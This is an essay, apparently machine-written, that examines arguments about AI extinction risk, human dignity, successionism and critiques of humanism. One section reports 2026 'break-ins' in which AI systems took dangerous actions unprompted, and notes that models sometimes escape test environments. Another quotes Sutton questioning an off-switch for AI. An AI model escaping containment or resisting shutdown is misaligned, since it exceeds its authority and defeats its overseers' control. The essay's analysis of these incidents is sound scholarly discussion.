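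Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do so at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an average gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. In Jeffrey Sanford Russell's sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations, and the two discuss how far this would protect him.

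Price replies that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that estimates of disaster from AI are far from tiny. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 forum post, similarly objects that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combined low probabilities with huge stakes. Ordinary precautions fit that description too. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt.

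Price's reply succeeds against the charge that all warnings of extinction are muggings, because someone who puts the risk at 3 percent is not relying on a tiny probability. But the reply depends on how good such estimates are, and the philosopher David Thorstad thinks people often give them without enough support. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, from 2025, he criticizes writers who cannot show that a claim about the distant future is likely and instead argue that it deserves at least a 1 percent chance, which is sufficient for their argument if the stakes are high enough.

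Thorstad answers that most detailed claims about the future must have very low probabilities, because there are so many of them and they cannot all be true. He imagines a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. That future would be dreadful, but this is no reason to give it a 1 percent chance of happening. The probability falls further when an argument needs several such claims. If three independent claims each have a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

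Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticizes, replied in a comment that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than the claims in dispute. Yetter-Chappell is right that a 1 percent chance of an enormous loss matters a great deal, but somebody still has to justify the 1 percent estimate. Thorstad's criticism mostly concerns the idea that humanity could have an immensely long and populous future if it survives the present dangers. People who fear AI because it might kill everyone now alive do not need that idea, so they have fewer claims to defend.

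### Probabilities with no agreed basis

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the estimates themselves. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have records of many similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid by combining records of small impacts with physics, but no comparable theory describes how AI and society will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

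A good track record cannot show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet a standard scoring method would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

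Price replies that AI differs from other risks only in degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, and people who have to choose must use whatever estimates they have. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes the risk is zero because there is no reliable number for it. It gives less reason to think the estimates are informative, because the engineers knew that earlier shuttle flights had come back with damaged seals, and AI forecasters lack evidence of that kind.

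Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader asked how they could know this if such risks are too uncertain to estimate. Their more modest advice is easier to defend. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk.

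Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can even list the possible AI catastrophes, let alone assign them probabilities. They recommend more speculation, done in a disciplined way. Their model is an American government program that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb. The bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, and independent insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two teams would repeat the exercise as they learned more.

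This would expose vague scenarios, because an underwriter cannot price a catastrophe without knowing what happens in it. The prices would still be judgments. Underwriters are usually careful because a bad estimate loses them money, but that reason does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### A worked example

Suppose a government has $1 billion and must spend it on one of two dangers. Faulty medical software is certain to kill 20,000 people, and the money would prevent half of those deaths, saving 10,000 lives. The other danger is that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive. The number of lives saved on average by spending the money on that danger is:

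8 billion × the probability of extinction × the share of that risk the money removes

The software figures and the shares are invented. The probabilities of 3 and 0.38 percent are the two medians from the tournament, and one in 10 million is Price's limit.

| Probability of extinction | Share of the risk removed | Lives saved on average | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% | 240,000 | Extinction |
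| 0.38% | 0.1% | 30,400 | Extinction |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 800 | Medical software |
| 3% | 0.001% | 2,400 | Medical software |
| 0.01% | 10% | 80,000 | Extinction |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 800 | Medical software |

Spending the money on extinction risk becomes the better choice when the probability of extinction, multiplied by the share of that risk the money would remove, passes 1 in 800,000. At Price's limit, the software is the better choice even if the money would remove the whole risk. A danger can therefore be serious enough to investigate even when spending a particular billion dollars on it would be a poor use of the money.

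People who argue about AI discuss the probability of extinction much more than the share of that risk that spending would remove, although both matter equally to the result. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the two together, suggesting in a passage quoted by Thorstad that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That comes to an expected 80,000 lives, which would favor spending on preventing extinction, but the 1 in 100,000 figure is another judgment with no record behind it. The share could even be negative, because research that makes AI easier to control can also make it more useful and so speed up its development. If the share is negative, a higher probability of extinction would be a stronger reason not to spend the money that way.

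The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out harms such as a biased program rejecting a job applicant. It also counts only people now alive. Including enough future people would make preventing extinction the better choice in every row, however low the probability, and bring back the problem of the mugger.

### When "if" turns into "then"

The calculation always includes the probability, but public argument often leaves it out. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized this omission in debates over nanotechnology and human enhancement. People begin with an improbable "if" and move to a "then" that demands immediate attention, as though the "if" were settled. In his clearest example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research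 today is complicit in murder. A campaigner does the same by saying that if superintelligence would kill everyone, AI companies are already gambling with people's lives.

Nordmann calls this speculative ethics, and thinks it wastes ethical concern, which he considers scarce. He also objects to shifting the burden of proof onto skeptics. One of his targets is a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this to creationists who demand equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists cannot absolutely prove evolution. The comparison is unfair, since Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. Human-level AI by 2050 also seems much less far-fetched now than in 2007.

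Another of Nordmann's examples shows the strengths and weaknesses of his approach. Paralyzed patients using brain implants could transmit 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Workshop participants projected that such patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann was right to distrust the projection, which proved too optimistic. But in 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Thinking about the ethics of such devices in 2007 would therefore have been worthwhile.

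Price can accept most of Nordmann's complaint. It is a mistake to forget that a catastrophe is hypothetical, but a government can prepare for one it considers unlikely, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down.

Nordmann makes an exception for global warming, because people first examined the evidence for the trend and did not have to assume any scientific breakthrough. He also accepts that people should scrutinize visions of the future that researchers use to justify work they are already paid to do. Superintelligence is now such a vision, since several companies have raised enormous sums to build it. Nordmann would presumably ask why society should accept that aim, rather than debate what life will be like once the companies achieve it.

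### What 81 academic papers take for granted

Bareis and colleagues looked for speculation of this kind in academic research. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, and found 233 records. After removing duplicates, they read 188 abstracts and chose 110 papers to examine in full. Of these, 81 met their criteria, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

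They found problems of three kinds:

- **Definitions.** Many papers define AI by comparing it with people, often through games and tests. A considerable proportion link loss of control to consciousness or sentience, and tend to assume that machines will acquire these instead of showing how. Papers often slide from AI to AGI, which they define poorly.
- **Probabilities.** Calculations of likelihoods and dates are very common. One philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures create an appearance of precision, make their authors look like experts on the future and press readers to act.
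- **Social conditions.** Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, politics or ownership on which AI depends. A rare exception compares uncontrolled AI to a market economy that already manipulates people in pursuit of profit.

The first criticism damages papers that rely on machine consciousness, but not Bostrom's argument, which does not need it. The second matches Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but Bareis and colleagues still make a judgment about probability, even without numbers. Their conclusion that extinction scenarios are not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritize implies that the probability is low, or that the chance of reducing it is small. The third criticism is the most useful, because a forecast that leaves out who owns the machines and who can turn them off omits much of what would decide the outcome.

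It is hard to tell how widespread these faults are, because Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts. They also read only peer-reviewed work in English. They acknowledge that many critics of the extinction framing publish elsewhere, but so do many of its advocates, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who made their fullest cases in books.

Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for anyone reading a warning about AI. Its main questions amount to these:

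- Does the author infer general ability from success in games and tests?
- Does the subject change from AI to AGI, and if so, how does one become the other?
- Does the author treat extinction as an event whose probability people can calculate?
- Does the argument take account of economics, infrastructure, ownership and regulation?
- Does the author, or the author's employer, gain from drawing attention to AI?

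These are good questions, but they are all about weaknesses in warnings. A reader could apply the checklist carefully and never ask whether a reassuring article had any better evidence. Price would want at least one more question, about what happens if the skeptic is wrong.

### How speculative is the warning now?

A search made in 2024 could not include the accounts of gradual disempowerment and accumulating harm that appeared in journals and preprints in 2025. These accounts discuss work, culture, government and surveillance at length, so the criticism that extinction scenarios ignore society applies less to them, even if Jedlička is right that they underestimate how much people would resist.

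The search also came before most of the relevant evidence about AI systems themselves. The extinction argument has several steps, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some far better than others.

The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI systems can take dangerous actions that nobody told them to take. METR's assessment of Anthropic is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, despite the weak results in Epoch AI's test. Neither of these steps is mere speculation any longer.

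The remaining steps are speculative. No system has become too capable for people to stop, and none has shown that it could kill or permanently disempower everyone. The break-ins also support the complaint about missing social conditions, because they depended on the companies' mistakes and choices as well as on the models' abilities.

Models sometimes escape during tests, but researchers can't infer from these incidents how often an escape would lead to catastrophe. The incidents could be more useful for estimating how much of the risk spending can remove. Researchers can measure how often models get out of a test environment, how long it takes anyone to notice, and whether better security reduces either figure.

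## What does it mean to say that AI threatens human dignity?

People who say that AI threatens human dignity mostly fear that machines will come to raise children, comfort the sick and judge the accused, and that people will start to think of themselves as slow, unreliable machines. All of this could happen without anyone dying, so a calculation that counts only deaths leaves it out, and a person can fear it while believing that AI will never cause extinction.

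Some critics think the word "dignity" is too vague to be useful, or even that it is harmful. What counts as a threat to dignity depends on what gives people dignity.

### What gives people dignity?

| Source of dignity | Who has it | How people could use AI to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| The image of God | Every human being, regardless of ability | Valuing people only for what they produce, or offering a machine in place of human love |
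| Rational agency | Beings that can reason and choose their own goals | Deceiving or manipulating people, or taking over choices that belong to them |
| Membership of the species | Every human being, and no machine | Altering or replacing what all humans have in common |
| Equal legal rank | Everyone whom the law treats as an equal | Deciding someone's case without reasons, a hearing or an appeal |

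The idea that dignity comes from rational agency owes most to Immanuel Kant. He wrote in 1785 that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas a rational being has dignity and so has no equivalent. The legal idea of dignity has an aristocratic past. Dignity once belonged to a small class of people whose standing entitled them to honor, according to an essay in The New Atlantis (2008). The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern law has extended that high rank to everybody.

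These grounds can lead to different judgments of the same case. Suppose a care home gives a woman with severe dementia a talking robot, and she is happier because she believes it is her daughter. Someone who bases dignity on being made in the image of God could object that the home has replaced love with an imitation. On Kant's view, deception is wrong, but the view is hard to apply here because the woman may no longer be able to reason about her own life. A lawyer concerned with equal rank would ask whether anyone entitled to speak for her had agreed. Basing dignity on membership in the human species guarantees that she has it, but does not settle whether the robot violates it.

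More capable machines would also challenge some grounds for human dignity more than others. If people have dignity because they reason, a machine that reasons might have it too. But if dignity comes from God or from being human, nothing a machine does can give it dignity or take dignity away from people.

In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, the theologian Ted Peters explains that the transhumanist Bostrom distinguishes the equal worth of all persons from dignity as a quality, an excellence that some people have more of than others. Technology could increase the second kind. Peters fears that if people relied on that kind alone, ordinary humans would lose out to posthumans with better qualities.

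The New Atlantis essay similarly complains that transhumanists find dignity in humanity's refusal to accept natural limits such as disease and death, so they admire people for what they might become and have a low opinion of what they are. This objection applies to anyone who bases all human worth on self-improvement, but not to someone who thinks people already have equal worth and would also like them to live longer.

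### Arguments first made against human enhancement

Much of the argument that human dignity should limit technology dates from the years around 2000, when scientists had cloned a sheep and were sequencing the human genome. The best-known advocates were writing about changes to human bodies, and only some of their reasoning applies to AI.

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, published "The Wisdom of Repugnance" in 1997 to oppose human cloning. He argued that people's revulsion at certain acts, such as incest or eating human flesh, can express a wisdom they cannot fully put into words. Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them.

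Someone who recoils from a chatbot that imitates a dead parent may likewise have noticed a wrong before being able to explain it. But another mourner may find the same chatbot comforting, and Kass's appeal to repugnance gives no way to decide between them. His more definite objection, that cloning turns having a child into manufacturing one, does not apply to the chatbot, because the company that makes it is not making a child.

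In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked what remains of a person after subtracting everything accidental, such as class, skin color and talent. He called the remainder "Factor X" and held that it entitles everyone to the same basic respect. He thought Factor X was the way reason, emotion, language and moral choice combine in a human being, rather than any one of them, and that it depends on genes that people share. Fukuyama feared that if some parents enhanced their children, humanity would no longer share one nature, and equal rights would lose their basis.

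AI does not alter human genes, so this argument does not apply to it directly. On Fukuyama's account, a machine that reasons well has only one ingredient of Factor X, and people lose nothing when it acquires that ingredient. His political worry applies more easily to AI. If a few people controlled systems far more capable than everyone else, they might stop treating others as equals, even though they all shared the same biology.

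In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing genes to give a child particular talents. Teenagers can question and reject the way their parents raised them, but not the genes their parents chose. Habermas thought people designed this way might be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives, and could never be on equal terms with whoever had designed them. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because the child would presumably have agreed to that.

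A company that tunes a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking is also shaping a person for its own purposes. But the teenager can find out, get angry and stop using the product, so the influence is more like upbringing or advertising than genetic design. Habermas's argument is stronger when the influence is hidden or begins in early childhood.

Habermas's argument fits AI systems themselves most closely, because developers choose a system's character in advance and the system has no say in it. If a machine were a person, training it to want what its makers want might be the wrong that Habermas described. The Catholic Church denies that a machine could be a person.

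### The Catholic position

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, gives the Church's reasoning. According to the note, AI performs tasks but does not think, because human intelligence involves a body, relationships with others and a desire for truth. People can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and a device that works only with data cannot. The note also traces dignity to God, who created people in his image, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person have as much of it as anyone else. The danger in comparing AI too closely with human intelligence is that people may begin to value one another for the work they can do.

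The note's account of human worth does not depend on people being better than machines at anything, so it would stand even if the note turned out to be wrong about what machines cannot do. In a footnote, the Vatican allows that a future AGI might appear truly intelligent, but holds that it would still be merely "functional". The note's claim about thinking is therefore a philosophical one about what intelligence is, not a forecast of what AI will achieve, and no test of performance could refute it.

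In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". In her exchange with Peters, the ethicist Carolina Sanz de la Fuente reviews the dangers the encyclical names, including economic decisions that serve only efficiency and profit, power concentrated in private companies, and an "anti-human vision" that would eliminate weakness. She objects that most of these existed long before AI. Her shorter list of problems that AI has created includes machines that imitate care, uncertainty about who is accountable, and small groups deciding which values AI should follow. On the last point, Leo insists that people must be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly.

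Her distinction is useful to legislators, because a rule about AI will not end a harm that mostly has other causes. It is a weaker objection to the encyclical, since a pope can condemn an old wrong that a new technology makes worse. Sanz de la Fuente also rejects the encyclical's view that humans rank above the rest of nature, and would cautiously support developing a posthuman species. Peters would rather keep the inherited idea of dignity, even if its metaphysics is out of date, until there is some assurance that individual people will not be lost.

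On October 30, 2026, Leo XIV spoke to AI scientists at a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life. He told them that machines are "instruments, not persons" (InfoVaticana, *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial*, 2026, in Spanish) and warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. According to the news agency AFP, his reason was that the people who develop AI agents must clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do.

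Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, though hardly anyone thinks that a company has human dignity. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The European Union never adopted the idea. Under such a system, a victim might win a case against an AI agent that had no assets, while the company behind it paid nothing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring insurance, so the argument from responsibility counts mainly against legal personhood without such safeguards.

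The pope's other reason, that machines are not persons, would rule out any rights proposed for a machine's own sake, but it depends on a correct view of what machines are. If an AI system could suffer, people who treated it only as an instrument might be wronging it. Sanz de la Fuente suggests borrowing Bostrom's concept of dignity as a quality and ascribing a lesser dignity to AI, in the hope that programmers and users would pause before acting. They could surely take the same care without ascribing dignity to AI.

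According to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), Leo also told the scientists that the most urgent challenge was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. Campaigners against extinction face much the same difficulty.

### People described as machines

The dignity framing can also be secular. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people degrade themselves when they call AI "superhuman". We don't call airplanes or cheetahs superhuman, even though they travel faster than any runner. The word usually describes someone who has human qualities and exceeds them, like Superman, who can love and grieve as well as fly. Today's AI systems feel nothing, so people who call them superhuman must first reduce being human to completing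 tasks.

Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Vallor was disturbed by his initial refusal to grant that human intelligence goes well beyond what current AI tools do, though she does not find the idea that the brain is a machine absurd. Later in the session he returned to her question and seemed to look for common ground.

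Bengio and Vallor were partly talking about different things. Bengio's warning is about what a machine could do to people and, like Bostrom's, does not require the machine to be conscious. Vallor objects to the word, which Bengio could give up without weakening his case. She agrees that governments urgently need to control powerful and unreliable AI.

Vallor's criticism is more damaging to definitions that companies use to set their goals. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Playing with a child has no market price, so it does not count. A definition made for engineers can become a theory of human nature if employers and schools adopt it. Vallor mentions schools that train pupils to give the expected answers to test questions, a practice that began long before chatbots.

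Vallor also claims that this way of talking "slowly corrodes our own self-understanding". Her evidence is that when she says ChatGPT is only generating likely sequences of words, someone in the audience tends to answer, "But so are we." The reply shows that some people hold this view, but they may not have got it from talk about AI, since philosophers have compared people to machines for centuries. Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made little difference to what readers thought of AI, but a test of Vallor's claim would have to measure what readers thought of people.

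She also does not expect the damage to be permanent. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed that people came to value home cooking more after microwave ovens had nearly replaced it.

### Would it be wrong for AI to replace humanity?

Successionists think AI may rightly replace people, whereas most people who warn of extinction take it for granted that humanity should continue. This view goes back at least to Moravec, but it became the subject of a public dispute after David A. Price described the "cheerful apocalyptics" of the AI world in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025.

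One of them is Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award that year. In the passages that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaves. He sees no reason why AI systems should not become more powerful than people if they become smarter. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

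Comparing AI to children assumes much of what is in dispute. Parents hope their children will outlive them without killing them, and society restrains grown children who become violent. Children are also certainly conscious. If AI systems were not, a world containing only machines would have nobody to enjoy what humans left behind. Sutton is right that human DNA by itself is an unlikely source of moral worth, but most defenders of dignity do not think it is one. Even Fukuyama valued human genes for the kind of life they make possible.

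Successionists also have a better argument. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* points out that any specific account of what makes life valuable could justify replacing humans. If happiness or intelligence makes life valuable, machines might have more of it. The reader wants people to think very carefully before making irreversible changes, but considers it "illegitimate to rule out all possible forms of successionism right now".

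Kant's distinction between price and dignity supports one objection to replacing people with happier machines. On his view, a person's worth does not depend on how much happiness they have, so a happier being is no substitute, just as loving parents would not exchange their child for a more cheerful one. This is a strong reason not to kill or push aside anyone now alive, but a weaker reason to keep the species going forever. If people freely chose to have no more children and left the world to machines, nobody would have been exchanged for anything. Someone who thinks that outcome would also be terrible needs a further reason, such as a duty to past generations or the value of human culture.

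Critics have often tried to explain why people believe in successionism rather than argue against it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats it as an idea that spreads because the risks of AI are painful to think about. A person can relieve the distress by deciding that humanity's replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well describe some converts, but it does not explain Moravec, who welcomed machine successors in the 1980s, when few people were distressed about AI. The need for comfort could also lead people to believe that AI is harmless, so the explanation does not show which belief is false.

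Others dispute what successionists want. The headline of Landymore's article, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statements. He speaks openly and says he could accept the outcome, which is different from hoping for it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) calls for a "new humanism" to stop the successionists from winning. It quotes former member of Congress Brad Carson, who wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". A few quotations from prominent people do not show how many researchers disagree with Carson.

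### Work, care and responsibility

Arguments about extinction tend to depend on probabilities. Someone arguing that AI threatens dignity can usually leave these aside, because the effects in question are often already visible and the dispute is about whether they are harmful.

Economists who study AI and work often ask how many jobs will disappear. The Vatican note also discusses the jobs that remain, in which employers may monitor workers automatically, strip them of skills and make them keep pace with machines. It describes work as a path to personal growth and a source of relationships. If so, a government could replace every lost wage and still leave people worse off. Many jobs offer little growth, however, and Vallor would gladly let AI do tax returns and dangerous cleanup work. The practical question is who decides which work is worth keeping, and neither the Vatican nor Vallor says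 much about what workers themselves want.

The dignity framing also puts responsibility back on people. The note quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". In the case of the 2026 break-ins, this principle directs attention to the companies that ran the tests. Blaming a company does not make its next model safer, so engineers would still need to know why the models acted as they did.

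*Antiqua et Nova* says that existential risk "demands serious attention", but regards misuse by malicious people as more immediate and pressing. The note estimates neither danger, and it appeared more than a year before the break-ins, in which nobody involved in the testing meant to harm the victims. A concern for dignity does not require ranking misuse above extinction. Killing everyone would violate dignity on any of the four grounds, so a person could accept all that the Church teaches about human worth and still put extinction first.

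Little research has measured how much the dignity framing changes public debate. The closest evidence comes from Social Change Lab's British trial, in which messages about damage to relationships did more to move people to act than messages about extinction.

The dignity framing produces one of its firmest rules in medicine. The Vatican accepts AI as an aid to diagnosis, but holds that decisions about treatment must always remain with a human being. It fears that machines would otherwise replace the relationship between patient and doctor and make illness lonelier. Where doctors working with AI do as well as AI alone, the rule does little harm. If a system working alone made fewer fatal mistakes, more patients would die under the rule, and a hospital would have to decide how many additional deaths to accept.

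## Do conventional ideas of human nature and dignity cause harms of their own?

People who warn that AI threatens human dignity usually assume that the idea of dignity protects people. Some philosophers and social scientists think the idea also does harm, because people can use an account of what makes humans special to justify mistreating those who seem not to fit it. Defenders of slavery, for example, said that Africans lacked reason. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many justify this by saying that animals are not human.

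Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

1. Some people and animals, and perhaps some future machines, suffer serious harm.
2. Ideas of human nature or human dignity help cause that harm.
3. People who warn that AI threatens humanity overlook it.

Slavery and the slaughter of animals certainly occur, though people disagree about whether killing animals for food is wrong. Harm to machines is hypothetical, because nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether conventional ideas of human nature and dignity cause these harms, and whether people neglect them.

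Few authors make the whole argument. Ali (2024) comes closest in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, which connects AI and its "purported" existential risk to shifts in "the line of the human", the boundary between those who are considered human and those who are not. In Ali's account, Europeans once ranked themselves above people they considered less than human. As those people won recognition as human, some Westerners began to aspire to a higher category, the transhuman. He has also suggested that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people dominant as others challenge them.

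Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, makes a similar case against transhumanists rather than people who warn about AI. Most of the other writers in this debate argue only that conventional ideas of the human do harm, without claiming that warnings about AI ignore that harm.

### A "human" modeled on one kind of person

Critical posthumanists reject the idea of a fixed, superior human nature. Their name is confusing because transhumanists use "posthuman" for the enhanced beings they hope people will become. Critical posthumanists want to replace an idea of what humans are, not the human body. *On Progress and Reason*, an earlier article by Thomas, quotes the literary theorist Cary Wolfe's remark that "posthumanism is the opposite of transhumanism".

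In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti makes the central argument that conventional ideas of human nature cause harm. "At the start of it there is He: the classical ideal of 'Man'", she writes. She argues that European humanists measured humanity against this white, male, able-bodied figure, so anyone who differed from him looked inferior instead of merely different. She also objects to ranking humans above other species.

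Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist and theorist, made a more historical version of the argument in 2003. She holds that Western Europeans mistook their own conception of the human, which she calls Man, for humanity as a whole. In the Renaissance, Man was a rational citizen, and colonized peoples appeared irrational by comparison. From the nineteenth century, Man was a winner in natural selection and economic competition, and colonized people, Black people and the poor appeared to be the losers. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology draws on Wynter to describe how Europeans and Americans left Africans and Indigenous peoples out of their image of humanity, which exposed them to enslavement and extermination. It adds that men kept women out of politics by saying they were less rational.

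One of Wynter's examples is a debate that the Spanish crown arranged at Valladolid in 1550. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that Indigenous Americans lacked the reason to govern themselves, so Spain could rule them by force. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who had lived in the Americas, also judged them by their capacity to reason, but argued that they were fully rational.

Wolfe thinks that humanists who try to protect everyone's dignity keep relying on a particular idea of what a human is, and that this idea makes discrimination possible. A defender of humanism can say instead that Sepúlveda applied a good standard dishonestly. Sepúlveda's debate with Las Casas supports Wolfe to the extent that Las Casas had to prove something about Indigenous people that nobody asked Spaniards to prove about themselves.

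It is less clear that the idea caused the conquest. The Spanish had been taking land and labor for more than fifty years before the debate, so Sepúlveda was justifying an existing practice. Slavery is also far older than European humanism. A justification can still prolong a practice by making it easier to defend, but people who profit from conquest can usually find another justification. British abolitionists relied on the same idea, that being human matters, when they circulated the image of a kneeling slave asking, "Am I not a man and a brother?"

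Wynter wants to keep the idea of the human but have an account of it that covers everybody, an aim many defenders of dignity could accept. Her criticism therefore counts against particular definitions of the human, whereas Braidotti's also counts against placing humans above all other beings.

Thomas argues that transhumanists have inherited the old ranking, because calling a change an "enhancement" assumes that some ways of being human are better than others. Transhumanists usually answer that individuals can decide for themselves, a principle they call morphological freedom, which includes the right to refuse any change. Thomas doubts that such choices will be free in a competitive economy. *O godności transczłowieka* ("On the Dignity of the Transhuman"; Grabińska, 2026) mentions a prediction that less enhanced people will end up serving the more enhanced, much as animals now serve humans.

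### Do human rights need animals at the bottom?

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally, whoever feels it. He reasoned that an animal's species, like a person's race, is no reason to care less about its pain, and he called the failure to recognize this "speciesism". The principle does not require people to treat animals and humans alike, since their interests differ (a pig has no interest in voting, for example), but it does require a reason other than species for hurting an animal.

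In "Human Rights without Human Supremacism" (2018), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka criticizes some recent theorists for basing human rights on a dignity that places people above animals. He calls this philosophically suspect, because any ability that might justify the ranking is missing in some human beings. He also thinks it defeats its own purpose, since psychological research suggests that people who place humans far above animals are more prejudiced against other humans. He would base rights on the vulnerability of any being with a subjective experience of the world.

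Jeremy Waldron's account of dignity as a high legal rank, now extended to everybody, is a partial reply because it doesn't require any human being to be inferior. Kymlicka can object that a rank is high only if somebody is below it, and that animals now fill that place. But many benefits of rank, such as the right to a fair trial, are just as valuable to each person when everyone has them.

Humans' high rank in nature can also bring duties. The "Great Chain of Being" is an old picture of nature as a ladder with humans near the top. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, wrote in Commonweal in 2023 that some people took it as permission to dominate the living world, while Catholic social thought stresses a duty to look after it. Singer would presumably ask why people who have that duty may still eat animals.

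### Whom does each standard leave out?

Some defenders of dignity base it on reason and others on being human. Suppose that under the reason standard, a being has dignity only if it can now weigh reasons and choose its own goals. Under the species standard, every member of *Homo sapiens* has dignity and nothing else does. The hypothetical machine in the table is conscious and can reason as well as an adult.

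| Case | Reason standard | Species standard |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn infant | Excluded | Included |
| Adult with a profound cognitive disability | Excluded | Included |
| Chimpanzee | Excluded, unless simple planning is enough | Excluded |
| Conscious, reasoning machine | Included | Excluded |

The standards give the same result only for the chimpanzee. A being that a standard excludes may still have some protection, since many countries punish cruelty to animals, but it would have no claim to the special worth that defenders of dignity have in mind.

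People have tried to repair the idea that dignity depends on reason. One version requires only the potential to reason, which includes infants but excludes adults who will never reason. Another includes any being whose kind normally develops reason. This covers both infants and disabled adults, but it makes their worth depend on what other humans can do. It would also exclude a chimpanzee that somehow learned to reason like a person, because chimpanzees normally don't.

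A standard based on the capacity to suffer would include all four, if the machine can suffer. It would also include mice. The capacity to suffer is a good reason not to torture mice, but it does not explain why every adult should have a vote.

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha had profound cognitive disabilities, objects to comparing people like her daughter with animals. She argues that philosophers who draw such comparisons often know little about the people they discuss and miss what those people share with those who love them. In Kittay's view, being human is like belonging to a family, which nobody has to earn. The comparison also has an ugly history, because institutions have treated disabled people as less than human. Singer wants to raise the status of animals, but a reader could accept his comparison and conclude instead that disabled people matter less.

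The species standard therefore has the practical advantage that a doctor or official who follows it never has to decide whether a patient is intelligent enough to count. But this advantage requires only that being human be sufficient for dignity, not that it be necessary. A country could guarantee dignity to every human being and still recognize it in a chimpanzee or a machine on other grounds. Kittay's argument supports the guarantee but does not show that nonhumans must be excluded.

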